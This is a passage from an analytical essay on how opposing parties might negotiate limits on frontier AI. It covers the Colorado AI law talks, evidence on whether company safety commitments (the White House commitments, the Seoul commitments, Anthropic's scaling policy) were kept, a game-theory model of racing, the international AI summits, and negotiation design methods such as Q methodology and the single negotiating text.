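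The negotiators changed what they were willing to accept, but nothing in this account suggests that they changed their opinions about AI. Both sides had good reasons to compromise. If the talks failed, the old law would take effect at the end of June, which the companies wanted to avoid. The civil rights groups had seen legislators postpone the law once and could expect them to do so again. The parties could also trade terms such as deadlines and shares of liability. A halt on superintelligence offers fewer terms to trade.

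It is harder to say how good the agreement was for each side. TSS Colorado quotes the governor and the head of the state's chamber of commerce, who was pleased with the terms on liability and lawsuits, but nobody from the unions or civil rights groups. *AI policy group makes recommendations* (Birkeland, 2026) reports that Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who had sponsored the original law, welcomed the group's work but reserved judgement until he had seen the details. He wanted people to know how to find out about a decision and correct mistakes, and he wanted the law to be enforceable. The working group could only recommend a text to the legislature, so its members had changed their positions but were not yet bound by the new ones.

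### A result that would settle the question

To test whether joint visioning changes positions, researchers would have to compare it with ordinary negotiation in disputes where the parties have something to lose. There are too few frontier AI companies for a proper experiment, but smaller disputes about AI are common, for example over data centres, chatbots in schools or automated hiring. Researchers could recruit the parties to 40 such disputes and choose 20 disputes at random to begin with two days of joint visioning. The other 20 would spend those two days on extra negotiation, with equally good mediators and the same deadlines.

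Each organisation would send delegates who can make commitments on its behalf. Before the first meeting, it would give a neutral party a sealed list of the terms it would accept and those it would refuse. Its delegates would also record their forecasts and the future they want. Afterwards, reviewers who do not know which talks began with visioning would compare the agreements with the sealed lists. The delegates would answer the same questions again, so the researchers could see whether changes in their opinions accompanied changes in their organisations' positions.

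If the visioning groups accepted previously refused terms more often than the other groups did, and those terms were just as specific, that would show joint visioning is useful. If their forecasts converged but they still refused the same terms, interests or values would be the more likely obstacle. If they only came to like each other better, organisers could save two days by going straight to negotiation.

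A clear success in these smaller disputes would justify trying the same procedure with frontier companies and the groups that want to stop them. The result there would be decisive if a company accepted a limit on its most capable models, or a campaign dropped its demand for a halt, after ruling out that concession in its sealed list.

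## Whether agreements, once made, are kept

Colorado's negotiators agreed on a text, and supporters of joint visioning hope the parties to the AI dispute can do the same. Such agreements matter only if somebody behaves differently afterwards. Organisers of visioning exercises rarely find out whether anyone does, because most publish their results soon after the last workshop. But for his 2007 thesis, Quist went back to three Dutch backcasting projects five to ten years later. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) is a later journal article on the same subject.

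### Three Dutch projects, years later

Quist interviewed participants and looked for later activities in research, business, government and public interest groups. Two of the projects had led to a good deal of such activity, and the third to almost none.

| Project | What followed | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Novel protein foods, 1993–1997 | A research programme; new products from food companies, which invested at least several million euros | The agriculture ministry ended its active support, partly because it considered the meat sector economically important |
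| Combined uses of farmland (for example for nature, recreation and water), 1993–1997 | A programme in the Winterswijk region; similar visions elsewhere; changed practices at the province, the water board and the water company | Conflicting EU market policies |
| Sustainable food in households, 1998–2000 | Very little; the three visions "faded away" | Funders rejected the proposals for further work |

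Even the successes stayed small. The Dutch continued to eat meat, and Quist describes the successes as niches that could become first steps towards a larger change.

In the two successful projects, senior people in the participating organisations protected the work, and somebody championed the vision. Some participants also contributed money or a lot of unpaid time. Having a single vision and concentrating on follow-up from the start helped. Government money paid for most of the later work.

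Participants' influence over the content mattered less than one might expect, since they had the most say in the household project, which was unsuccessful. Participants learned something in all three projects, but groups of them reached a shared view of the problem or its solution only in the two successful ones.

Three projects are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, since the household project lacked several of them. Quist had also worked on meat alternatives in the protein programme and run the household project himself. But he found that the household project failed, which makes it less likely that he was flattering his own work.

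As the projects went on, new participants adjusted the visions to suit their own organisations, so the projects kept a general direction more than an agreed text. Follow-up was easiest where someone could gain from it. A food company could sell a meat alternative, whereas the ministry had a meat industry to protect. AI companies that make safety promises are in a position more like the ministry's, because they would have to give up something valuable to keep those promises.

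### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, and Apple a year later. The promises included letting people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and marking AI-generated images and audio.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then searched material the 16 companies had published before the end of 2024 for evidence that each had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the rest.

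The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging about 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The results section gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports are too low to produce that figure. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but this includes companies that passed because they make no images or sound. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

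Some scores are probably too low, because a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. Others may be too high. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. A company could have scored well by carrying on as before. The White House had set up no way to check compliance. Still, the commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI.

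### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The promises that sixteen companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the companies' commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

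METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published frameworks, so eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had none. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name only six companies without a framework. The difference appears to be IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul but are on neither of their lists. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the deadline that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise.

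Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Eight of the companies also appear in the White House study:

| Company | White House commitments met, according to Wang and colleagues | Seoul framework score, according to Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
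| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for Seoul) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things. The Seoul scores are low partly because the standard comes from much older industries. But a company that combined the best passages from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, so competitors have already shown that stronger promises are possible. Both studies reward companies for documenting what they do, which may be why the order of the companies is so similar.

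Many frameworks are vague about the decisions that would require the greatest sacrifice. Most say that the company "may consider" pausing, or would pause "as appropriate", and leave the final decision to its executives. None defines an acceptable level of risk clearly enough for outsiders to check. Measures against loss of control are especially weak, with a median score of 6%. Nine of the twelve frameworks have no process for finding kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet.

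Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promised, so a company could score well and still break its promises. They mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also have a small conflict of interest, because most of them work at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

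The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they give their reasons publicly, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification. In February, xAI promised to have outside teams test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it might give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also removed from its draft specific danger thresholds, some of which Grok 4 had already exceeded. Google DeepMind replaced a promise to update its safety arguments with a statement that it may do so if necessary.

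### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known promise to stop. It ruled out training or deploying models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

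The old promise was already weaker than it sounded. In the 2025 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was proceeding without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Stelling and colleagues still gave that version the highest score.

Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone can make the world less safe, because the least careful companies then set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that it is hard to tell when a model has become dangerous, that there is political hostility to regulation, and that no company could achieve certain security measures alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going. Anthropic replaced the pledge with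 a promise of regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

In July 2026, a panel of seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

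Several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The grades rely largely on public documents, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questions. But Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge, so that part of the finding does not depend on the reviewers' judgment.

Anthropic may be right that stopping alone does little good, and Alexander's case against unilateral pauses supports that view. But the company also had competitors in 2023, when it made the pledge. The pledge made more sense if other companies or governments would soon adopt similar limits, and when too few did, Anthropic withdrew it. Under the new condition, Anthropic is most likely to pause when it is well ahead and has the least to lose by pausing.

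Anthropic has still shown restraint since dropping the pledge, postponing the pre-training of its next frontier model to January. But competitors and governments cannot plan around restraint that a company decides on month by month. Anthropic did at least explain the change at length, as the Seoul text requires.

Negotiators could learn from this to write down the conditions that companies otherwise leave unstated. "We will stop if these three competitors stop" is a weaker promise than "we will stop", but a company is more likely to keep it.

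### Why a company might break a promise it wanted

A company can sincerely want an agreement and still have a reason to break it. Suppose companies A and B can each show restraint or race ahead. The numbers are invented and show how much each company values each outcome.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

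Both companies prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to a race (1 each). But if B shows restraint, A can get 4 instead of 3 by racing, and if B races, A can get 1 instead of 0 by racing too. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change the result. If an inspector catches a racing company with probability p, and the company then pays a penalty F, racing costs it pF on average. Restraint is then better in both columns as long as

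4 − pF < 3 and 1 − pF < 0,

which both mean that pF must be greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, the inspector must catch more than half of all violations. With a penalty of 10, anything above a tenth is enough. Governments can therefore make up for poor inspection with heavier penalties, up to a point.

Small penalties do little to deter a company that stands to gain much more by breaking an agreement. California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own safety framework. If one violation let a company release a model early and earn an extra $300 million, the fine would take less than 1% of that gain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That would outweigh the same $300 million gain if the company thought regulators were more likely than not to catch it.

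Inspection can also work without a fine, because the other company can respond by racing too. Suppose the two companies make the same choice repeatedly, and after each round there is an 80% chance of another. The game could end, for example, because one company gains a permanent lead. If both keep showing restraint, each can expect a total payoff of 15. If A races and B notices and responds after four rounds, A can expect only 13.9. If B needs five rounds to notice, A can expect 15.1, which makes cheating slightly better than restraint.

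Whether a company keeps its promise can therefore depend on how quickly inspectors find a violation. It also depends on how soon the companies expect the contest to end. If the chance of another round fell below one in three, A would gain by racing even if B noticed after a single round. A company that expects superintelligence very soon may think the chance is that low.

But the table may be wrong about what the companies want. If A's leaders would rather slow down together than win, racing alone might be worth 2 to them instead of 4. They would then show restraint if they thought B was more than 50% likely to do so, and would race otherwise. Even if B's leaders felt the same, both companies could still race out of fear. To avoid that, they would need good evidence about each other, but they wouldn't need fines. The heads of several companies have publicly supported a coordinated slowdown,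 which fits this second version, but a company that wanted to win could say the same things.

Existing frameworks already make companies' commitments depend partly on what their competitors do. Google DeepMind's framework allows it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model would add little to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. If one company lowers its standards, the others could then lower theirs without breaking any promise.

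The frameworks are much less helpful on inspection. None of the twelve frameworks commits a company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. A competitor needs to know what the company actually did, preferably within weeks.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

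Governments could carry out the inspections and impose the penalties. They have held four large AI summits since 2023. The first was called the "AI Safety Summit" and the fourth the "AI Impact Summit".

| Summit | What governments agreed | Who signed or declined | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Britain, November 2023 | To cooperate on understanding the risks of frontier AI, including possible catastrophic harm | All 28 countries present and the EU signed, including the US and China | The main subject |
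| Seoul, May 2024 | To work on thresholds for severe risks and connect their safety institutes | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China took part but did not sign | One of three aims, beside innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | To promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China; the US and Britain declined | One aim among many |
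| New Delhi, February 2026 | To spread the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation | Almost 90 countries and organisations signed, including the US, China and Britain | One of seven themes, as "secure and trusted AI" |

The Seoul summit was the first where safety shared the agenda with other goals, and the law firm Freshfields lists the summit's three aims. In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit statement for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. The British government thought the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

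Both countries rejoined the others in signing the New Delhi declaration, but it required very little of anyone. Leading AI companies also made new voluntary commitments there to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments are useful, but they would not make any company stop training a dangerous model.

Governments kept some of the promises from these summits. Those at Bletchley backed a shared scientific assessment of AI risks. Yoshua Bengio led it, and it first appeared in time for Seoul. The work required money and experts, but no government had to restrain its own companies. The ministers in Seoul also wanted proposals for risk thresholds ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. This was the harder promise, because agreed thresholds would have given the public a standard for judging when a company should stop.

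A longer list of signatures is therefore a poor measure of progress. The US refused the Paris text and accepted the New Delhi text a year later, but it still did not support international rules. At the New Delhi summit, its delegation rejected global governance of AI altogether.

Some later statements were more urgent. Axios reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a UN conference in Geneva in July 2026 that ours may be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines coexist. In September, the US and China announced a dialogue. Two governments can check each other's conduct more easily than ninety can, but the dialogue does not limit what either country's companies may build.

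### Promises that became law

Supporters of weak promises can reply that nobody expected the promises to work alone. A company that publishes a safety framework shows legislators that such a document is possible, and a law can later require one from every competitor.

This has partly happened. A few companies began to publish frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice. In 2025, California's SB 53 made a published framework compulsory for large frontier developers. The EU's code of practice also requires one from its signatories. SB 53 has a counterpart to the Seoul rule about changes, under which a developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks before that requirement took effect in January 2026.

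The voluntary promises may not have caused the law, because California's legislators had proposed compulsory safety protocols in SB 1047 three months before the Seoul summit. The governor vetoed that bill. The companies' frameworks probably made its milder successor easier to pass, since the companies had already done some of what it required.

Turning a company's own promises into law also gives it a reason to promise less. SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their frameworks, but a framework that says the company "may" pause is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. To avoid rewarding vagueness, a law would have to set a minimum itself, for example by stating which test results require a company to stop.

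Weak promises can also delay a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Legislators who believe the problem is under control will have less reason to act.

### Testing promises that cost something

To find out whether promises change conduct, researchers need to know what companies did before they signed, and what similar companies did without signing. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, did not sign the Seoul commitments. If outside safety testing spreads as quickly there as at the signatories, the commitments probably had little effect on it. The comparison would be rough, since Chinese companies work under different laws.

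Researchers would also need a fair way to judge whether a company had complied. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes two options. A reviewer can assess compliance against the promises as written, but vague wording leaves much open to interpretation. Alternatively, the company or an outside firm can first translate each promise into specific controls, as is common in finance. For example, "We protect our model weights" might become a monthly check of who has access. Specific controls are also easier to follow, so they may improve compliance.

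California can enforce some of the promises that large AI developers make, but not others. If reviewers find that a company keeps its enforceable promises much more often than its other ones, the threat of a penalty probably matters. Reviewers would have to compare promises that are about equally hard to keep, because legislators may have chosen to make the easy ones enforceable.

The most informative case would be a company whose new model crosses a threshold that the company published in advance, while a competitor is close behind. If outside reviewers confirmed that the company stopped, we would know that a company can keep such a promise even when it risks falling behind. If the company changed the threshold instead of stopping, we would know that the promise did not hold under that pressure.

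Such a case may be years away, or may come only once. The White House Accord provides an earlier and easier test, because each of the six companies is supposed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Hiring an auditor costs much less than stopping a model, so a company that misses this deadline will probably not keep a more expensive promise.

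## How to structure a process among opponents

Organisers can prevent some broken promises by designing the negotiation better. Before the parties meet, organisers decide who attends, which facts everyone takes as given, who writes the text, and what happens if the parties cannot agree. Most advice on these choices comes from facilitators describing their own work. Few researchers have compared one design with another, so the choices are often supported more by reasoning than by evidence.

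### Who convenes and who pays

A government that convenes the talks can also turn the result into law, but the other parties may see it as an opponent. A university or a religious body looks more neutral but cannot put the result into effect. Barnes (2026), in *Process Design*, therefore recommends several co-conveners respected by different sides, ideally with the government's endorsement. Barnes has worked on conflicts for more than thirty years, but her report does not test its guidance. In the AI dispute, a former company engineer, a union leader and a retired judge could convene the talks together.

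Barnes also warns that too much money can distort whom a process is accountable to. *New future perspectives through constructive conflict* (Ligtvoet, Cuppen and colleagues, 2016) describes a Dutch dialogue about the next 50 years of natural gas, which was part of a public-private research programme on gas. The dialogue produced six views of the future, and gas kept some role in all of them, even "In Renewables We Trust". A critic could easily suspect that the funding influenced this result, though the reason may be that gas supplied about 42% of the country's final energy and most interviewees worked with energy. An AI process could reduce such suspicion by pooling money from companies, governments and foundations before anyone sets the agenda. Part of that money could pay small groups for their time.

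### Choosing participants with Q methodology

Organisers can choose participants by mapping the stakeholders, searching newspaper cuttings, analysing arguments, asking stakeholders for names or drawing lots (Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, 2008). Drawing lots suits a public consultation, but a dispute between organisations needs participants who can speak for those organisations.

Most organisers invite a few people from each sector, which assumes that people in the same sector think alike. Cuppen, Breukers and colleagues (2010), in *Q methodology to select participants for a stakeholder dialogue*, showed that this can be wrong, using a Dutch dispute about energy from biomass (crops, wood and organic waste). They chose participants with Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935 to find viewpoints that several people share. It works as follows:

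1. Researchers collect what people say about the subject, for example in newspapers, on social media and in interviews. *How to design a Q-sample* calls this collection the concourse.
2. They cut it down to a few dozen statements that still cover the whole range of opinion.
3. They find respondents who are likely to disagree.
4. Each respondent sorts the statements on a grid, from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. Every position on the grid has a fixed number of places, so nobody can agree strongly with everything.
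5. A computer correlates each person's sort with everyone else's. Factor analysis, a statistical method, then finds groups of people who sorted the statements alike.
6. The researchers describe each group's typical sort as a viewpoint, with the help of interviews.
7. They invite people who are close to one viewpoint and far from the others.

An invented example with only seven statements shows what the computer does in the fifth step:

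| Statement | Safety researcher at an AI company | Executive of the same company | Campaigner for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should approve each step when AI designs its successor | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Outside evaluators should be able to stop a training run | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Slowing down would hand the lead to a rival country | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Medical progress justifies some risk | +1 | +1 | −1 |
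| Companies can judge the risks best | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| The public should decide whether anyone builds superintelligence | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Present harms deserve more attention than future ones | −2 | 0 | 0 |

All three people use the same seven numbers, which add up to 0 and whose squares add up to 12. To correlate two people's scores, the computer multiplies their scores for each statement, adds up the products and divides by 12. The researcher's scores correlate with the campaigner's at 5/12 (0.42) and with the executive's at −1/12 (−0.08). An organiser who invited the executive to speak for "industry" would therefore miss the researcher's viewpoint.

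*Q Methodology to Support the Design and Evaluation of Stakeholder Dialogue* (Cuppen, 2013) describes the biomass study in more detail. The researchers reduced about 200 statements to 60, and 75 people sorted them in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. The analysis found six viewpoints, from "Hit the brakes" to "Just do it, step by step". Two of the six had been absent from the main political debate. Of the 75 people, 42 each clearly fit just one viewpoint. The researchers invited 40 people, balanced across the six viewpoints.

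Cuppen also tested whether participants learned from the dialogue. Afterwards, 11 of them sorted the statements again, as did 12 people who had taken part only in the first sort. On average, the participants' sorts moved closer to the six viewpoints, while the other group's moved away. Cuppen concludes that participants understood the range of viewpoints better. But they had worked with descriptions of the six viewpoints throughout, so they may just have become used to thinking in those terms.

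The method depends on the analyst's judgement. Ligtvoet and colleagues kept six viewpoints because they wanted to open up the debate, whereas most such studies keep about three. *Impact of factor rotation on Q-methodology analysis* deals with another technical choice. If each viewpoint gets seats at a negotiation, these choices affect who is included, so each side should have its own analyst to check them. Companies could also tell their employees how to sort the statements. And someone who represents a viewpoint perfectly may have no authority to commit their employer, so the talks would need delegates as well.

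Some recent work on AI governance had few or no participants from industry. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a survey in rounds that looks for disagreement as well as agreement. It asked 29 European experts, few of them from industry, how feasible and desirable various policies were. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) involved city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups in a study of a public register of algorithms. It left out the developers of the system it used as an example, which was reasonable because the register was its main subject. But a process for setting rules for frontier AI should include someone who can say what a company would refuse.

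### Working apart before working together

Opponents can meet in mixed groups from the start, which saves time, or first work with like-minded people. Midgley, in *Critical Back-Casting*, recommends separate groups when participants cannot speak freely in front of one another. Barnes adds that weaker groups may need time alone to work out what they want. The Swedish forest study also used separate groups, but it ended before the groups met each other.

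At a meeting in the Dutch gas dialogue, participants divided ten points among six views of the future, and the organisers used the points to form small groups of like-minded people. Each group listed the assumptions its view would fail without and rated how important and how certain they were. The groups then had to defend their assumptions against other groups in two rounds, but nobody had to reach agreement. Some groups later revised their ratings.

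In a second one-day workshop, participants looked for strategies that would work in several of the six futures. They found some for companies but none for the government, because each future assumed different politics. The parties to an AI process might similarly agree on what an evaluator should test long before they agree on how much power a state should have.

Midgley is more optimistic, reporting from about 20 projects that separate groups usually discover wide agreement and then want to meet. But his projects mostly concerned services, such as those for older people or homeless children, and their providers and users probably wanted similar things. Companies that want superintelligence and campaigners who want to prevent it have opposing goals.

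### A shared baseline of scenarios

Negotiators can argue about facts indefinitely, so organisers should settle some of them beforehand. They can appoint a commission with experts from each side, as Barnes suggests, or adopt an existing baseline. One candidate is *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British Government Office for Science published in June 2026 as a common starting point for government departments.

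The scenarios combine six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Adoption is limited, and security measures contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | The same | Adoption is wider, many people lose their jobs, and security measures struggle |
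| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Labour markets adapt, and international standards keep most systems secure |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many people lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Misaligned systems pose severe risks, and a race pushes safety aside |

The Government Office for Science assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. This suits opponents whose estimates of the risk differ more than a hundredfold, because they only have to accept that each scenario could happen. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the British government so that users can add a policy and see what it changes.

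*Visioning and societal transformation* (Vervoort, van Haasbergen and Beaudoin, 2025) advises groups to first describe the future they want, then develop scenarios separately and test the vision against them. A company that wants to police itself would have to explain why it would still do so in Take-Off. A group that wants a halt would have to explain how anyone could enforce one in Open Frontier, where capable models are widely available. If both have to change their plans, they may find a measure that works in several scenarios.

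A baseline can favour whoever made it, though. For the first edition in 2023, the Government Office for Science combined the extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways, removed the implausible combinations and let experts vote on the remaining 13. The new edition keeps five scenarios and draws on experts from government, academia and industry. Civil society groups could reasonably ask to add a scenario of their own before accepting the set.

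### Shared vision planning

Opponents may trust a calculation more if they helped build it. Around 1980, the engineer Richard Palmer calculated that the Washington area would need only two new reservoirs if Maryland, northern Virginia and the city managed their water together. His computer model was so opaque that the solution did not get a fair hearing. He then built a simpler simulation, and representatives of the water utilities used it in a game to try out decisions. The exercise led to an agreement in 1981.

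The US Army Corps of Engineers developed this into shared vision planning during its National Drought Study of 1989 to 1993. The method now works roughly like this:

1. Planners visit meetings that people already attend, such as those of water boards and boating groups, and earn the trust of the leaders there.
2. Planners and stakeholders agree on their objectives and on how to measure success.
3. They build a computer model together, in software that lets everyone see and change the assumptions.
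4. They make practice decisions in public with preliminary data. This shows which data are missing and which criteria people really use.
5. They make the simulated climate more and more extreme until a plan fails, and then improve the plan.
6. After the decision, they keep monitoring the results and adjust the plan.

Only two of the five test cases in the National Drought Study counted as successes. The study's leader later wrote questions to help planners decide whether to use the method. The method also contributed to a water compact between Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the compact expired when the three governors could not agree on how to continue it.

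A shared model of AI research could start with two numbers, the *t* weeks evaluators need to test an AI model and the *g* weeks a company needs to build its successor. By the time the evaluators report, the company could have built *t*/*g* further generations. If *t* is 6 and *g* is 24, the successor is a quarter finished. If AI automates the research and *g* falls to 3, the company could already have built two untested generations. The parties could agree on this consequence even if they disagree about whether *g* will ever fall that far.

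But engineers know how water flows through a reservoir, while nobody has comparable knowledge of how quickly AI could improve itself. A more elaborate model could make guesses look like measurements, so the parties should be able to change every number in it.

### A structured contest

Opponents often discover the loopholes in an agreement only after they have signed it. Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation*, describe a way to look for them earlier, which they call adversarial futuring. They tried it for about two hours at a 2025 conference with 12 researchers who study how people interact with self-driving vehicles. The researchers formed two groups, and each went through these steps:

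1. The group draws cards and writes a story about a person and a vehicle.
2. It draws a policy topic, such as privacy, and chooses one thing that could go wrong.
3. It splits into designers, who propose a technical solution, and policymakers, who propose a rule.
4. The designers find a way to obey the rule and still cause harm. The policymakers write a rule that seems to address the problem but undermines the design.
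5. Both sides revise their proposals and discuss what changed.

One group imagined a street-cleaning vehicle that adopts a seven-year-old. The group's policymakers wanted to subsidise manufacturers whose vehicles had few conflicts with people. The designers responded with a button that lets people stop the vehicle from recording conflicts, which could keep them hidden. The policymakers then required every vehicle to carry government software that detects conflicts, which created a risk of state surveillance.

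Yu and colleagues found that the proposals tended to move harm elsewhere instead of removing it, which is useful to know before signing anything. But the researchers were playing roles, and the study did not test whether the contest produces better rules than an ordinary discussion. Ligtvoet and colleagues cite research in which people who really disagreed helped a group more than devil's advocates did, which suggests that AI companies and their critics could get more out of the contest than role players. A company that finds a valuable loophole might keep quiet about it, though, so organisers should also pay outside engineers to attack the draft.

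### The single negotiating text

If every party brings its own draft, each change looks like a concession to an opponent. With a single negotiating text, a neutral drafter first asks each party separately what it needs and why, and then writes a text that is no party's own proposal. The parties criticise it without having to accept any of it. The drafter revises it and asks for criticism again. Once the drafter can no longer improve it, the parties accept or reject the whole text.

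Simmons (2022) credits the method to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor. The United Nations used a version of it at its conference on the law of the sea. Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* recounts that delegates turned to it in 1975 after six weeks of deadlock. They asked the chairmen of the three main committees to write one text each. In the *Informal Single Negotiating Text*, the president described it as a procedural device that did not prejudice any delegation's position. When the conference combined the texts in 1977, delegations kept the right to suggest revisions (United Nations, 1977).

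The delegates now had something to amend, but they did not adopt a convention until 1982, and the United States voted against it. Critics of a revised draft complained that it served coastal states at the expense of landlocked ones. A single text can therefore favour some parties even when it is officially neutral.

US President Jimmy Carter used the method at Camp David in 1978 to mediate between Egypt and Israel. The US State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings* shows that he met the two leaders separately on the first day and spent more than two hours with the Israeli prime minister that evening. An American negotiator at the failed 2000 summit writes for the Carnegie Endowment that Carter kept control of a text through more than twenty drafts, while the Americans in 2000 lost control of their summit. But the 2000 summit also had to deal with Jerusalem, and good drafting would not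 have given the Palestinian leader the Arab support he needed to concede anything on it.

The drafter, whether a person or an AI mediator, has considerable power, as the chairs of the EU's code of practice did. The drafter should therefore publish a reason for every substantial change, and the parties should be able to appoint another drafter.

### Agreement, dissent and reopening

A group can require unanimity, take a majority vote or leave the decision to a leader. Unanimity protects minorities but gives every party a veto. A majority can decide faster, but an AI company that loses the vote may ignore the result. Barnes recommends testing support before the group uses its decision rule. Each party could say that it will sign, will sign with reservations, will not sign but will not obstruct, or will oppose the text. A party that states its reservations may help improve the draft, but if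 it can only answer yes or no, it might reluctantly agree and resist later.

Organisers can leave dissent out of the final text, summarise it or let each party write its own. Leaving it out makes the agreement look stronger but can hide the conflict again. A summary is shorter, but whoever writes it may soften the dissent. Letting each party write half a page and attach it to the clause it disputes is usually better. In the biomass dialogue, the organisers kept drawing attention to the differences, and participants felt allowed to disagree.

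The parties also need to decide when they will reopen the text. A fixed date is easy to plan for but may come too late. A trigger, such as a new AI capability, responds to events, but the parties may dispute whether it has occurred. If any party can reopen the text whenever it likes, nobody can rely on it. The best choice for AI is probably a fixed date plus a few triggers, with an outside body declaring when a trigger has occurred.

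The rule that applies while an agreement is under review can matter more than the date of the review. The southern water compact lapsed when the governors failed to agree. If an AI agreement lapses in the same way, a company that prefers no limits only has to refuse every new text. If the old limits stay in force during the review, a group that likes them can keep them by refusing. The parties should openly choose between these rules before they know who will benefit from the delay.

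### An arbitration clause

Some questions will remain open even after many drafts. An arbitration clause, which the parties sign before they start, sends those questions to a political authority. It could read like this:

1. **Questions.** The authority decides only questions that need a common answer, that the parties have listed as unresolved, and that it has the legal power to settle.
2. **Form.** Each question comes on one page with two or three options. The supporters of each option write its text. A second page separates agreed facts from disputed ones.
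3. **Deadline.** The authority decides within 30 days. The parties fix in advance what applies until then and what applies if it misses the deadline.
4. **Reasons.** The authority publishes who decided, which facts they relied on, and why they rejected the main argument for each losing option. It must do the same if it later changes the decision.
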